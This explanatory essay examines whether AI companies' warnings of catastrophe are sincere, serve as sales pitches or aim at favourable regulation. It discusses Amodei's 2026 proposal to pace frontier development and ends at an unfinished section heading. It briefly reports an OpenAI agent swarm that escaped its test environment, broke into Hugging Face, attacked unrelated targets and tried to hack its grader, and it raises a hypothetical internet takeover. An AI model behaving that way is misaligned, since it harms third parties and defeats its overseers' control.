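# Why people warn about AI: money, national security and sincere concern

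## Who warns about AI, and what each speaker could gain

Many of the people who build or study artificial intelligence publicly warn that it could cause catastrophes. The harms they describe range from large cyberattacks and engineered diseases to existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Much of the audience distrusts them. AI companies sell the technology they warn about, and sceptics suspect that the warnings help them raise money, obtain favourable laws or win government backing against China. Defenders reply that the warnings are sincere. The argument is several years old, but it reached a mass audience in the United States only in September 2026.

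### The week of 8 to 14 September 2026

On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had trained AI models for about three years, first at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and then for roughly four months at Anthropic. In a post on X he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that those who build AI sincerely think it could kill everyone before the decade is out (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*), and added that "this is not a marketing stunt".

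Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities. By Thursday Coxon's post had passed 150 million views, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). Researchers at OpenAI had also backed him, while a senior Pentagon official had dismissed the warning as a "doom loop".

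On Saturday Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the whole AI industry to slow down. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, also agreed and promised to admit independent evaluators on the terms Amodei had proposed. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes his reply. President Trump disagreed on Sunday, telling reporters that "very negative forces" were raising fears about things that "won't happen" and that "whoever wins AI wins" (*Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, The Times of Israel).

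Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and many people interpreted the week's events in that light. They saw Hubinger's post as either a blunder or "a calculated dose of fear marketing", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. A few days later, Richard Seymour made the fullest version of the charge in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He argued that insiders who say their product could end humanity are telling investors that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented sums. Serazio made a similar case in October in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). In November, Anthropic priced its shares at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). It raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS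 News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

### What Amodei proposed

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which prompted the events of the second half of the week, is based on two worries. One is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. Amodei thinks it has drastically sped up progress since about the summer of 2026 and could outpace anyone's ability to understand the resulting systems.

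The other is an incident at OpenAI. During a test, a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks without constant supervision) escaped its confined environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. The agents attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Nobody came to harm. Amodei fears that a more capable swarm with the same tendencies could, within 6 to 12 months, take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

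His remedy is pacing: deliberately slowing the rate at which frontier models, the most capable models existing at a given time, improve. Training would continue. Companies would take longer to align and safeguard each model, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so. He proposes three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, continuing access of the kind an employee has. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, whatever its rivals did.
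2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult, Amodei concedes, and would need government support.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

At the end of November, Amodei (2026) published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He describes the third step as cooperation with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", the American rules that restrict which AI chips China can buy. He also reports that Anthropic has begun working with the embedded evaluators.

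In 2023 he thought a slowdown was pointless because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He now argues that an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. He adds that a coordinated slowdown would let developers do this work without losing their commercial advantage, and would let the United States keep its lead. A sceptic will notice that this plan is easier for him to propose because it would require little sacrifice from him, though it may still be a good plan.

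### Earlier warnings

In June 2026 Anthropic suggested a global system for suspending frontier development, provided no competitor used the pause to get ahead, and OpenAI suggested an international body that could slow development. Both companies had just filed preliminary papers for share sales. Gary Marcus, an academic known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, said the talk of a slowdown "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing". David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to bring in regulation that would sideline its competitors. Both remarks appear in The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*.

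The best-known earlier warning dates from May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman and Amodei signed it, as did Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind. Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google, and Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal, also signed. They had shared the 2018 Turing Award for the methods behind modern AI with Yann LeCun, then at Meta, who did not sign. The signatories therefore included people with a company to promote and people without one, and experts were already divided.

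### Truth, belief and gain

People who argue about these warnings tend to confuse whether the warning is true, whether the speaker believes it, and whether the speaker gains from it, although answering one of these questions does not settle the others.

A roofer who tells a homeowner that the roof will not last the winter gains if the homeowner believes him. He may have found rotten beams and be sincere and right, or he may have misread an old stain and be sincere but wrong. He may also say the same thing to every customer without inspecting the roof or believing what he says. His warning will still be correct for some customers, because some roofs are rotten, but he is telling the others a lie for money. All four cases are also possible for a neighbour with nothing to sell, except that an insincere neighbour would be acting out of mischief instead of for profit.

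The September dispute mixed two questions, whether the people warning about AI are sincere and whether they stand to gain. Coxon's line about a marketing stunt and Hubinger's assurance that staff "really do earnestly believe" in the danger both concern sincerity, while the critics were mostly talking about gain. Both sides could be right, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, holds that in Amodei's case both are. Karpf accepts that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes, but argues that his scheme "amounts to a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic". Coxon also believes in the danger but had less to gain, since he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have become his.

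None of this bears directly on whether AI will kill anyone. One of the few remarks in the exchange that did came from Anthony Ha, an editor at the technology site TechCrunch. He objected that "more than 10%" is a subjective probability with no calculation behind it that others could check. His comment appears in 凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch discussion. The objection is fair regardless of who employs Hubinger.

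People also hold beliefs more or less strongly. Karpf questions how strongly Amodei holds his view when it conflicts with making money, remarking that he "is not worried enough to delay going public". This criticism has some merit, but Amodei argues that a careful company does more good at the front of the field than behind it, so for him raising money and reducing risk are partly the same activity. Someone who accepts that premise has no reason to delay a share sale, however worried he is.

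### The groups that speak

A speaker has a conflict of interest when they gain from listeners believing a claim, whether or not it is true. Nearly everyone in this debate has one, but they do not all gain from the same claims.

AI developers have the most obvious stake. A warning can suggest to investors that the product is powerful, and it can invite rules that suit the firms already in the lead. Amodei's second step could also bring the companies an antitrust exemption, which they want because competitors who agree among themselves to slow down may break antitrust law. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call this request "a ruse". Warnings can also help developers recruit. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of its reputation for some responsible practice, and that customers sometimes respond in a similar way.

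But developers also have a good deal to lose. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, the companies feared that both parties would rush to slow or stop AI before the November elections. Fortune (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause development and ban superintelligence, citing the developers' own admissions as his reason.

Chipmakers have the opposite interest on several of these questions. Nvidia, which sells the chips that most frontier developers use, would probably sell fewer of them if the race slowed, and export controls close part of its market. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with the alarm two days before Amodei's essay appeared, according to Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. Huang and Amodei had been at odds all year over China and open-source AI, Parekh writes in *AI: Pacing 2.0* (2026).

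Kirsten Korosec of TechCrunch suspects that investors value an AI company more highly when it calls its product a threat to humanity, because they take the danger as a sign that its technology is ahead. Normally, you would expect such a warning to lower a company's value.

Officials argued both sides within days of each other. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, described a "blind race to build a death machine first". Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who usually stresses beating China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening". Trump wanted to keep the American lead in AI. All three were addressing voters eight weeks before an election.

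Campaign groups often stress the same danger as the AI companies while opposing those companies. The Center for AI Safety published the 2023 statement that Amodei signed, but on the day Anthropic priced its shares, the center signed a declaration against his firm. Its announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), contrasts the firm's safety branding with its "reckless attempt to build recursively self-improving AI". The AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes forecasts of AI development, wants far more than Amodei does. Its response to him, Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), calls for a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by an attempt at an international deal. These groups would have little reason to repeat a warning that existed only to lift Anthropic's share price.

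| Group | Tends to stress | Could gain | Could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Enormous benefits and serious danger, both near | Higher valuation, recruits, favourable rules, leave to coordinate | Public goodwill; freedom to build, if lawmakers order a pause |
| Chipmakers | Continued progress and open markets | Steady orders, looser export controls | Sales, if developers slow down |
| Investors | Growth; sometimes danger as proof of power | A rising share price | Their stake, if a disaster or a ban arrives |
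| Officials | Guardrails, or the contest with China | Votes, budgets, new powers | Blame for a disaster or for a lost lead |
| Academics | Long-run danger, present harms, or the limits of the technology | Attention, grants, standing | Reputation, if events contradict them |
| Campaign groups | Danger, and the companies' failings | Donations, members, influence | Credibility and access |
| Former employees | What insiders say in private | A public voice, a new career | Pay, shares, friends in the industry |

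Some speakers fit more than one category. Paul Christiano once led alignment work at OpenAI, later became head of safety at the US government's centre for AI standards, and joined OpenAI's board the week Coxon resigned. That same week, he warned that if anyone builds superintelligence without better alignment, people will permanently lose control of it. Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI. People who play down the danger have the same kinds of stakes as those who play it up. Nvidia sells chips, and Marcus has a reputation as a critic of hype to protect, so ignoring everyone with a stake would leave hardly anyone to listen to.

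### How interest and belief mix

Calling a warning marketing suggests that the speaker doesn't believe it. That is true of some people, but a warning can also coincide with the speaker's interests in at least two more ordinary ways.

In one of them, a person believes in a danger, on good or bad grounds, and also happens to profit from saying so. Korosec thought this was likely the case at the AI companies. In her view, many researchers and executives are probably worried, and their worry also suits the business. Her colleague Sean O'Kane added that the companies involved in the recent incidents seemed not to have fully mastered their own models, and that the incidents did not look like packaged publicity.

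What a speaker could gain can also influence what they believe, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), Ziva Kunda argued that people are more likely to reach the conclusions they want to reach, but only if they can find a justification that seems reasonable to them. They search memory for supporting facts and examine welcome evidence less critically than unwelcome evidence. This feels to them like ordinary thinking, and they aren't lying.

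In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues tested whether people's side in a dispute biases how they judge it. Participants read the file of a lawsuit over a road accident, played either the plaintiff or the defendant, and guessed what a judge would award. Although the experimenters paid them for accurate guesses, those who played the plaintiff still guessed higher than those who played the defendant. The gap shrank by more than half when participants learned their side only after reading the file, so much of the bias arose during the reading. Employees of an AI company, like the participants who knew their side from the start, read the evidence after learning their role.

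It is less clear which way the bias should push them. Someone with shares in an AI company would welcome the thought that the technology is immensely powerful, but would be very reluctant to conclude that it may kill everyone and that they should stop building it. They can reconcile the two by believing that the technology is dangerous and that careful people should therefore be among those who build it. Amodei holds a view of this kind. Under the name "Race to the Top" he argues that a careful company can prove responsible practices workable and so lead its rivals to copy them. He denies that this means hurrying to build safe AI before others build the unsafe kind, but he does say that the approach works better for the company in the lead. His conclusion may be true, but because it is also comfortable, the argument for it should be examined closely. Coxon noticed something similar from inside.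 In Axios' *Scoop* (2026) he describes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and about China, which he thinks can help people to justify pressing ahead. On his account, interest had distorted the staff's view of their rivals and pushed them towards building faster.

Selection is a rival explanation. People who already thought AI would be powerful and dangerous may have gone to work on it for that reason. Amodei says he was working on AI's risks in 2016, years before Anthropic existed, so his present shareholding cannot have produced his original concern, though it may have affected what he now thinks should be done. Samuel Marks, who works on the oversight of AI systems at Anthropic, wrote during the September week that the more senior an AI company's employees are, the more worried they tend to be. His observation fits all three explanations equally well, because senior people see more of the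 unreleased models, tend to hold more shares, and in many cases joined early, when worry about AI was a common reason for joining.

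## How a warning can help to sell a product or raise money

The simplest suspicion about AI warnings is that they help to sell AI. On this theory, when a company says that its model is dangerous, listeners conclude that the model must be powerful. Customers and investors then pay more for a part in it, and recruits become more eager to join. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", and Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, asks the companies to stop "doom trolling". The tactic works only if listeners take danger as a sign of power and then act on that belief, which is more likely for investors than for most other people.

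### From danger to power to money

A warning can help to sell a product only if the danger implies that the product is powerful. A car maker might sell more cars by announcing that they were too fast for public roads, but it would sell fewer by announcing that their brakes failed. Warnings about AI often suggest both that it is powerful and that it is unreliable. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face showed skill, but they also attacked targets unrelated to their task, which no business wants from software inside its own network.

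A company can emphasize the impressive part of a warning. Quanta Magazine (2026) gives an example from OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4, a document describing the model's training and failures. The card reported that GPT-4 had got a human worker to solve an online test designed to keep machines out, but left out the human prompts and interventions that had helped it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari and others then retold the story to large audiences. Companies publish system cards voluntarily, and the magazine suggests that OpenAI made its product sound scarier than it was because this is "the best advertising money can't buy". The omission made the model look more independent than it had been, but it is not known whether this brought OpenAI any customers.

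Listeners also need a reason to judge a model's power by a warning, since they often have better evidence. Customers can try a released model. On 8 September 2026, the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI was briefing reporters on a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models, according to Fortune (2026), and said it had begun training a much more powerful one. A result like that demonstrates ability more directly than a warning about extinction. Outsiders learn something new from a warning mainly when it concerns models they cannot yet use. Axios notes that the big developers work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them, and see early training data on future models months ahead. Exaggerations about these models are also the hardest for outsiders to catch.

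Investors care about those future models more than customers do, because a share price depends on expected profits. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) develops a theory about this. He argues that ordinary hype is short-lived because people soon find out whether the product works. What he calls deep hype promises that civilisation will be transformed at some vague later date, so nobody can check the promise now and money keeps coming in. He counts existential danger among the uncertainties that sustain the excitement. The paper is theoretical and relies on statements by industry leaders, so it doesn't measure what moves investors. The theory also doesn't fit some of the September warnings well. Amodei, for example, fears an internet-wide attack within 6 to 12 months, and by late 2027 everyone will know whether it happened.

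Fear of extinction gives investors no reason to prefer a bakery to an AI company, because shares in both would become worthless if AI killed everyone. Suppose an investor thinks an AI company has a 20% chance of being worth $5 trillion and an 80% chance of being worth $0.5 trillion, for an average of $1.4 trillion. If a warning persuades the investor that the technology is more powerful than it seemed, and the 20% becomes 40%, the average rises to $2.3 trillion. But a ban would ruin the AI company and spare the bakery. With these invented figures, the warning no longer raises the investor's valuation if it also convinces them that lawmakers are about 39% likely to shut the company down.

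A warning may also advertise the company's caution. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* points out that talk of immense danger reinforces the idea that only a few companies can build the technology safely. That idea can help a company obtain favourable rules as well as money. Anthropic probably has the most to gain from it, since it already has a reputation for responsible practice. But this only works if listeners think the company is more careful than its rivals. Coxon's and Hubinger's posts were poor advertising of this kind because they cast doubt on Anthropic's own safety.

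### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype", according to the definition quoted by Jacobin. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), a paper about AI products that do not work, makes the same point, that critics of a technology often hype it themselves because that makes its dangers look larger.

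The complaint was originally about critics, who can easily help a company by believing its claims. Suppose a start-up says its software can read emotions from a face. A critic who takes this on trust warns that employers will read every worker's feelings. The warning then supports the start-up's claim, and may be more convincing because it comes from an apparent opponent. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) describes something close to this in the making of the European Union's AI Act. Early drafts reflected concern about mass emotional manipulation, and campaigners had to redirect attention to the harm that emotion-reading software was already doing, much of it because the software didn't work. Vinsel has continued to criticise critics. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises a 2024 essay in which he scolds progressive academics for studying the latest hyped inventions when older technologies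 are hurting people now.

Seymour's Jacobin essay applies the word to the industry's own staff. He accepts that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say, but he objects to the theory of danger itself. He argues that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat does. In his account, researchers describe a model as if it had goals because this predicts its behaviour well, then slip into treating those goals as real causes that could produce further goals, such as self-preservation.

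This part of his case is weaker than the part about money. A faulty thermostat can overheat a house without wanting anything. Likewise, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face whether or not they had goals in any deeper sense. A description that predicts behaviour well may be good enough for deciding what precautions to take.

Other recent versions of the argument put more weight on the market. Serazio argues that companies with record valuations need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end the species. He jokes that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely handle some work emails. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, compare the alarm with a moral panic, sociologists' term for public outrage far out of proportion to the harm that set it off. In the classic cases,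 politicians and newspapers direct the outrage at a marginal group, whereas AI companies lead the alarm about their own product while also asking for capital, subsidised energy and looser environmental oversight. Luccioni and LaCroix write that saying a technology can destroy civilisation "implicitly certifies" its power and therefore its market value.

The linguist Emily Bender was blunter in a BBC article of April 2026, *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them*. She called the companies' warnings part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", as quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). The word "unsubstantiated" matters because a warning is criti-hype only if it exaggerates the AI's power. A model that produces new mathematics is powerful in at least one respect, whoever profits from the news. The claim that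 such a model could also kill everyone is separate, and nobody has shown that it is true.

Inflated claims about AI may hurt buyers first. Branko Marcetic argues in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) that such claims have encouraged people to use AI in war and health care before it was ready. People who do not know the technology then accept even its wrong answers.

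### GPT-2, the model OpenAI held back

Sceptics often cite OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, a model it announced on 14 February 2019. GPT-2 could continue almost any text it received, sometimes for several coherent paragraphs. In the best-known sample, it invented a news report about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. OpenAI withheld it, along with the training data and training code, and released a version less than a tenth of the size. The company said it was worried that people could use the full model to produce false news articles, impersonate others, and automate spam and abuse. Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's research director, co-wrote the technical paper.

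Newspapers reported that OpenAI had built an AI too dangerous to release. Many researchers were annoyed. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher then at Nvidia and Caltech, accused OpenAI of spreading fear, exaggerating the novelty of its work and preventing others from reproducing it. OpenAI had conceded that other groups could build something similar. It described its decision to withhold the model as an experiment, meant to start a discussion about publication before stronger models arrived.

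OpenAI released larger versions in May and August. Also in August, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released its own full model on 5 November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

Critics concluded that OpenAI had raised a false alarm and enjoyed the publicity. Defenders replied that nine months of caution had done little harm, and that the habit would matter more for later models. Both sides were partly right, since GPT-2 itself turned out to be fairly harmless, but machine-written spam and fake articles became common once better models were cheap.

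The case supports only one part of the sales theory, that a warning can attract attention. OpenAI had no product on sale, so it could not have been trying to attract customers. It did need money, and in March 2019 it set up a profit-making arm to attract investors. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. The timing suggests that the warning may have helped, but Microsoft could examine the technology directly and also wanted OpenAI as a customer for its computers. Critics recalled the episode when Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos model in 2026.

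### The share market on 14 September 2026

Technology shares moved in different directions when investors first had a chance to react to the September 2026 call for a slowdown. Amodei's essay appeared on a Saturday, and Altman endorsed it before American exchanges reopened on Monday 14 September. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that Nvidia was down more than 3% that morning, and the chipmakers Intel, AMD and Marvell were down between 5% and 6%. Alphabet, which owns Google, was up almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%, while Amazon was down about 1.6%.

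Chipmakers' shares fell. If investors had heard only that AI was more powerful than they thought, the shares should have risen, because a more valuable technology needs more chips. But the news also included a proposal to build more slowly, which directly threatened chip orders. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, explained the split by saying that if progress slows, Microsoft, Amazon and Google can stop building data centres and collect the returns on those they have, but Nvidia depends on their continuing to spend. Dan Ives, another analyst, thought that Meta and other developers would use the time to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic.

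The day was a poor test in other ways. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was publicly traded, so there was no share price to measure how the warning affected the companies that gave it. Their backers' share prices are unclear evidence, since Alphabet and Amazon both own part of Anthropic and one stock rose while the other fell.

Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) also reports that oil settled at $105.68 a barrel after Saudi Arabia shut a pipeline, that the yield on 30-year US government bonds climbed to 5.38%, and that traders put the chance of an interest-rate rise that week at 88%. These pressures could explain why the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, closed down 0.48%. They explain the gap within the technology industry less convincingly. The index's technology sector lost 1.67%, while communication services, the sector that contains Alphabet and Meta,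 gained 2.79%.

So investors probably took the call to slow down as bad news for the companies that supply AI developers. That counts against the cruder forms of the sales theory, in which frightening talk raises the value of everything connected with AI. It doesn't show whether such talk raises the value of the developers themselves.

Anthropic's valuation doesn't show whether its warnings helped it raise money either. Investors valued the company at $380 billion in February, according to Axios, at $965 billion by June, according to Bloomberg, and at $1.5 trillion when it sold shares in November. It issued warnings throughout that period, but it also released better models, and investors would have paid more for those anyway. The valuations show only that the warnings did not prevent a record share sale.

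### A slowdown as a way to save money

Some commentators think the companies stood to gain more from the slowdown than from the fear. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. Each generation of models is expensive to train, and a rival can make it obsolete within months. If all developers slowed down, each could earn money from a model for longer before paying to replace it.

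Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, reaches a similar view while accepting that concern about safety motivates the proposal. He argues that models have improved so fast that several business problems have built up, and that slower improvement would shrink those problems. One concerns the harness, the software around a model that lets it carry out tasks as an agent. Thompson had expected Anthropic and OpenAI to earn high profits because a model works best with a harness designed by its own maker. He has since become less sure, partly because Microsoft's chief executive told him that Microsoft's harness would run models from several companies. If customers can easily swap one model for another, a developer needs time to give them other reasons to stay.

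The argument is plausible, but it fits poorly with the theory that warnings of danger help to sell a product or raise money. A company trying to impress investors with unlimited power would not normally promise to use it more slowly. Both could be true if investors want a spectacular future but lower spending in the meantime.

If saving money were the main purpose, spending should fall, but there was no sign of that in September. Luria said the developers had not announced any halt to training, and that until they did, "they're not actually slowing down". OpenAI had begun training its more powerful successor model as recently as 28 August.

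### Fear as a bad advertisement

Warnings that frighten people can also drive customers away. An NBC News poll of 1,000 voters in March 2026 found that only 26% viewed AI positively. Axios noted that this made AI less popular than ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. Several AI chief executives told Axios privately that they feared a movement to ban AI before the 2028 election. Axios concluded that warnings are effective for fundraising but scare consumers.

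The poll does not show that warnings made AI unpopular. Until September much of the American backlash was about lost jobs, electricity bills, faked images and data centres, which people can object to without believing that AI could cause extinction. Axios cites a 2025 Stanford report in which more than 80% of people in China were optimistic about AI, against 39% of Americans, and says that fear of AI is largely American. American executives talk more about catastrophe, but the two countries differ in so many other ways that the comparison is weak evidence that warnings caused the gap.

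Companies' paid advertisements are a better guide than their warnings to what they think will sell. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and the empowerment of entrepreneurs. On television, AI companies offer to organise a book club, write a child's fan letter or help with a eulogy. Serazio thinks the two kinds of message complement each other, because warnings of doom establish that the technology is powerful and advertisements make it seem an ordinary part of life. That may be right, but marketing departments test what persuades people, and if fear helped to sell products such as email software, one would expect to find some of it in the commercials.

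Other industries with dangerous products have generally played down the danger. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) recounts that tobacco companies questioned the evidence against cigarettes for decades and that nuclear power companies always minimized the risk of accidents. Kayser-Bril concludes that AI companies have invented a radically new strategy. The same history supports another reading, that warning people about one's own product is usually bad for business and that AI companies are doing it at least partly for some other reason.

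A warning's effect on demand has probably changed over time. Fortune (2026) notes that when Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, people mostly found AI astonishing and there was no public backlash against it. By September 2026 a backlash had formed. Talk of extinction might therefore have been nearly free publicity in 2023 and a political liability three years later. Some readers now draw the plain conclusion stated in the title of Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*.

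Business buyers are harder to assess. A bank choosing an AI system may be impressed that it can find weaknesses in software, but the bank's lawyers will ask what happens if it finds them in software it wasn't supposed to test. Axios suggests, without giving figures, that a bad pitch to consumers could still win over large business customers. There seems to be no published experiment in which purchasing managers or investors read a company's warning and then say what they would pay. It would not be difficult to run one in which half the participants read that a model is highly capable and the other half read that it is highly capable and dangerous. The difference between their offers would show how much the mention of danger raises or lowers what they would pay. Until then, the central claim of the sales theory rests on reasoning about what such people ought to find attractive.

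### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

A related accusation is that the warnings help AI companies by distracting people from discrimination by algorithms, exploitation of workers and pollution from data centres. The journal Nature made this case in a 2023 editorial, urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and responds to it. Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, has argued since 2023 that such talk draws attention away from people whom AI already harms.

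Lennard (2026) writes in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that, whatever the executives believe, talk of existential risk is "a highly convenient way" to avoid the harms already known. She finds the timing suspicious because the September warnings came as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines.

Kayser-Bril offers the most specific evidence that officials were distracted. He reports that a 2016 US government document and a 2021 European Commission document did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In a speech in September 2023, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the industry-backed statement on extinction and moments later praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had drawn up in the United States. Some months after the speech, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

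This is evidence that officials' language changed, but not that the new language caused the weakening, since companies and several European governments were also lobbying against strict rules on economic grounds. The act the EU adopted in 2024 still regulates AI in hiring and policing. It also places duties on the makers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the 2021 draft did not, so concern about large future risks led to some new rules too.

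Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the accusation that warnings about existential risk distract the public from AI's immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in all. The February 2024 experiment had 3,000 American participants, the May experiment had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June experiment had 4,800 Americans.

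The researchers assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups read five news headlines with short introductions: one group read about existential dangers of AI, another about its immediate harms, and the third about its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the headlines would differ between groups in subject but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

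If the accusation is right, people who have just read about extinction should rate immediate harms lower than the control group does. The table gives the differences, and its last column gives the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for testing many hypotheses at once.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Corrected probability |
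|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
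| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines raised belief that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Most of the results for immediate harms were also slightly higher, perhaps because bad news about AI made people a little more worried about all of it. The exception was in the second study, where participants' ratings of how serious immediate harms would be were 0.42 lower. That drop narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, and a critic could fairly call it a sign of distraction. But the third study was larger and found no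 such drop. Every group in that study, including those who had just read about extinction, rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

The experiments are weaker evidence about attention than their title suggests. A participant who rates two dangers separately can give both a high score, whereas a newspaper editor has to choose which stories go on the front page. The participants also answered straight after reading five headlines, so the studies did not test the effect of years of such coverage. They were volunteers on a paid survey site, not legislators deciding which bill to debate or foundations deciding what to fund. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

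Campaigners' experience suggests that talk of extinction does not hold the public's attention well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about existential risk have failed to mobilise the public for long, because people avoid thinking about death and cannot connect the danger to their own lives. In their message tests, concern rose more when the subject was jobs, relationships or mental health. A company that wanted to distract voters from those subjects could find that talk of extinction works poorly, though it might still distract a minister who is more interested in the fate of civilisation than in rules for software used in hiring.

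The two concerns do not always compete for the same supporters. Garrison Lovely's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), published in Jacobin a week before Seymour's essay, treats both extreme disruption of work and dangers to security as existential risks. It argues that managing either means taking on the concentrated power of the AI industry. Local disputes over data centres also continued after the September warnings. In November, Luccioni and LaCroix, who believe that apocalyptic talk distracts from real harms, described opposition to data centres as one of the most bipartisan issues in the American midterm elections. They listed New York State and San Francisco among the places that had temporarily halted construction.

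## How a warning can bring rules that favour the company giving it

An AI company can also profit from a warning if lawmakers believe it and pass rules that hurt the company's competitors more than the company itself. This would be regulatory capture, the shaping of rules or regulators to serve the regulated industry or some firms in it. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, calls capture the most popular of the cynical explanations for the companies' warnings, but thinks all of these explanations are plainly wrong.

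### How a rule can help the firms it covers

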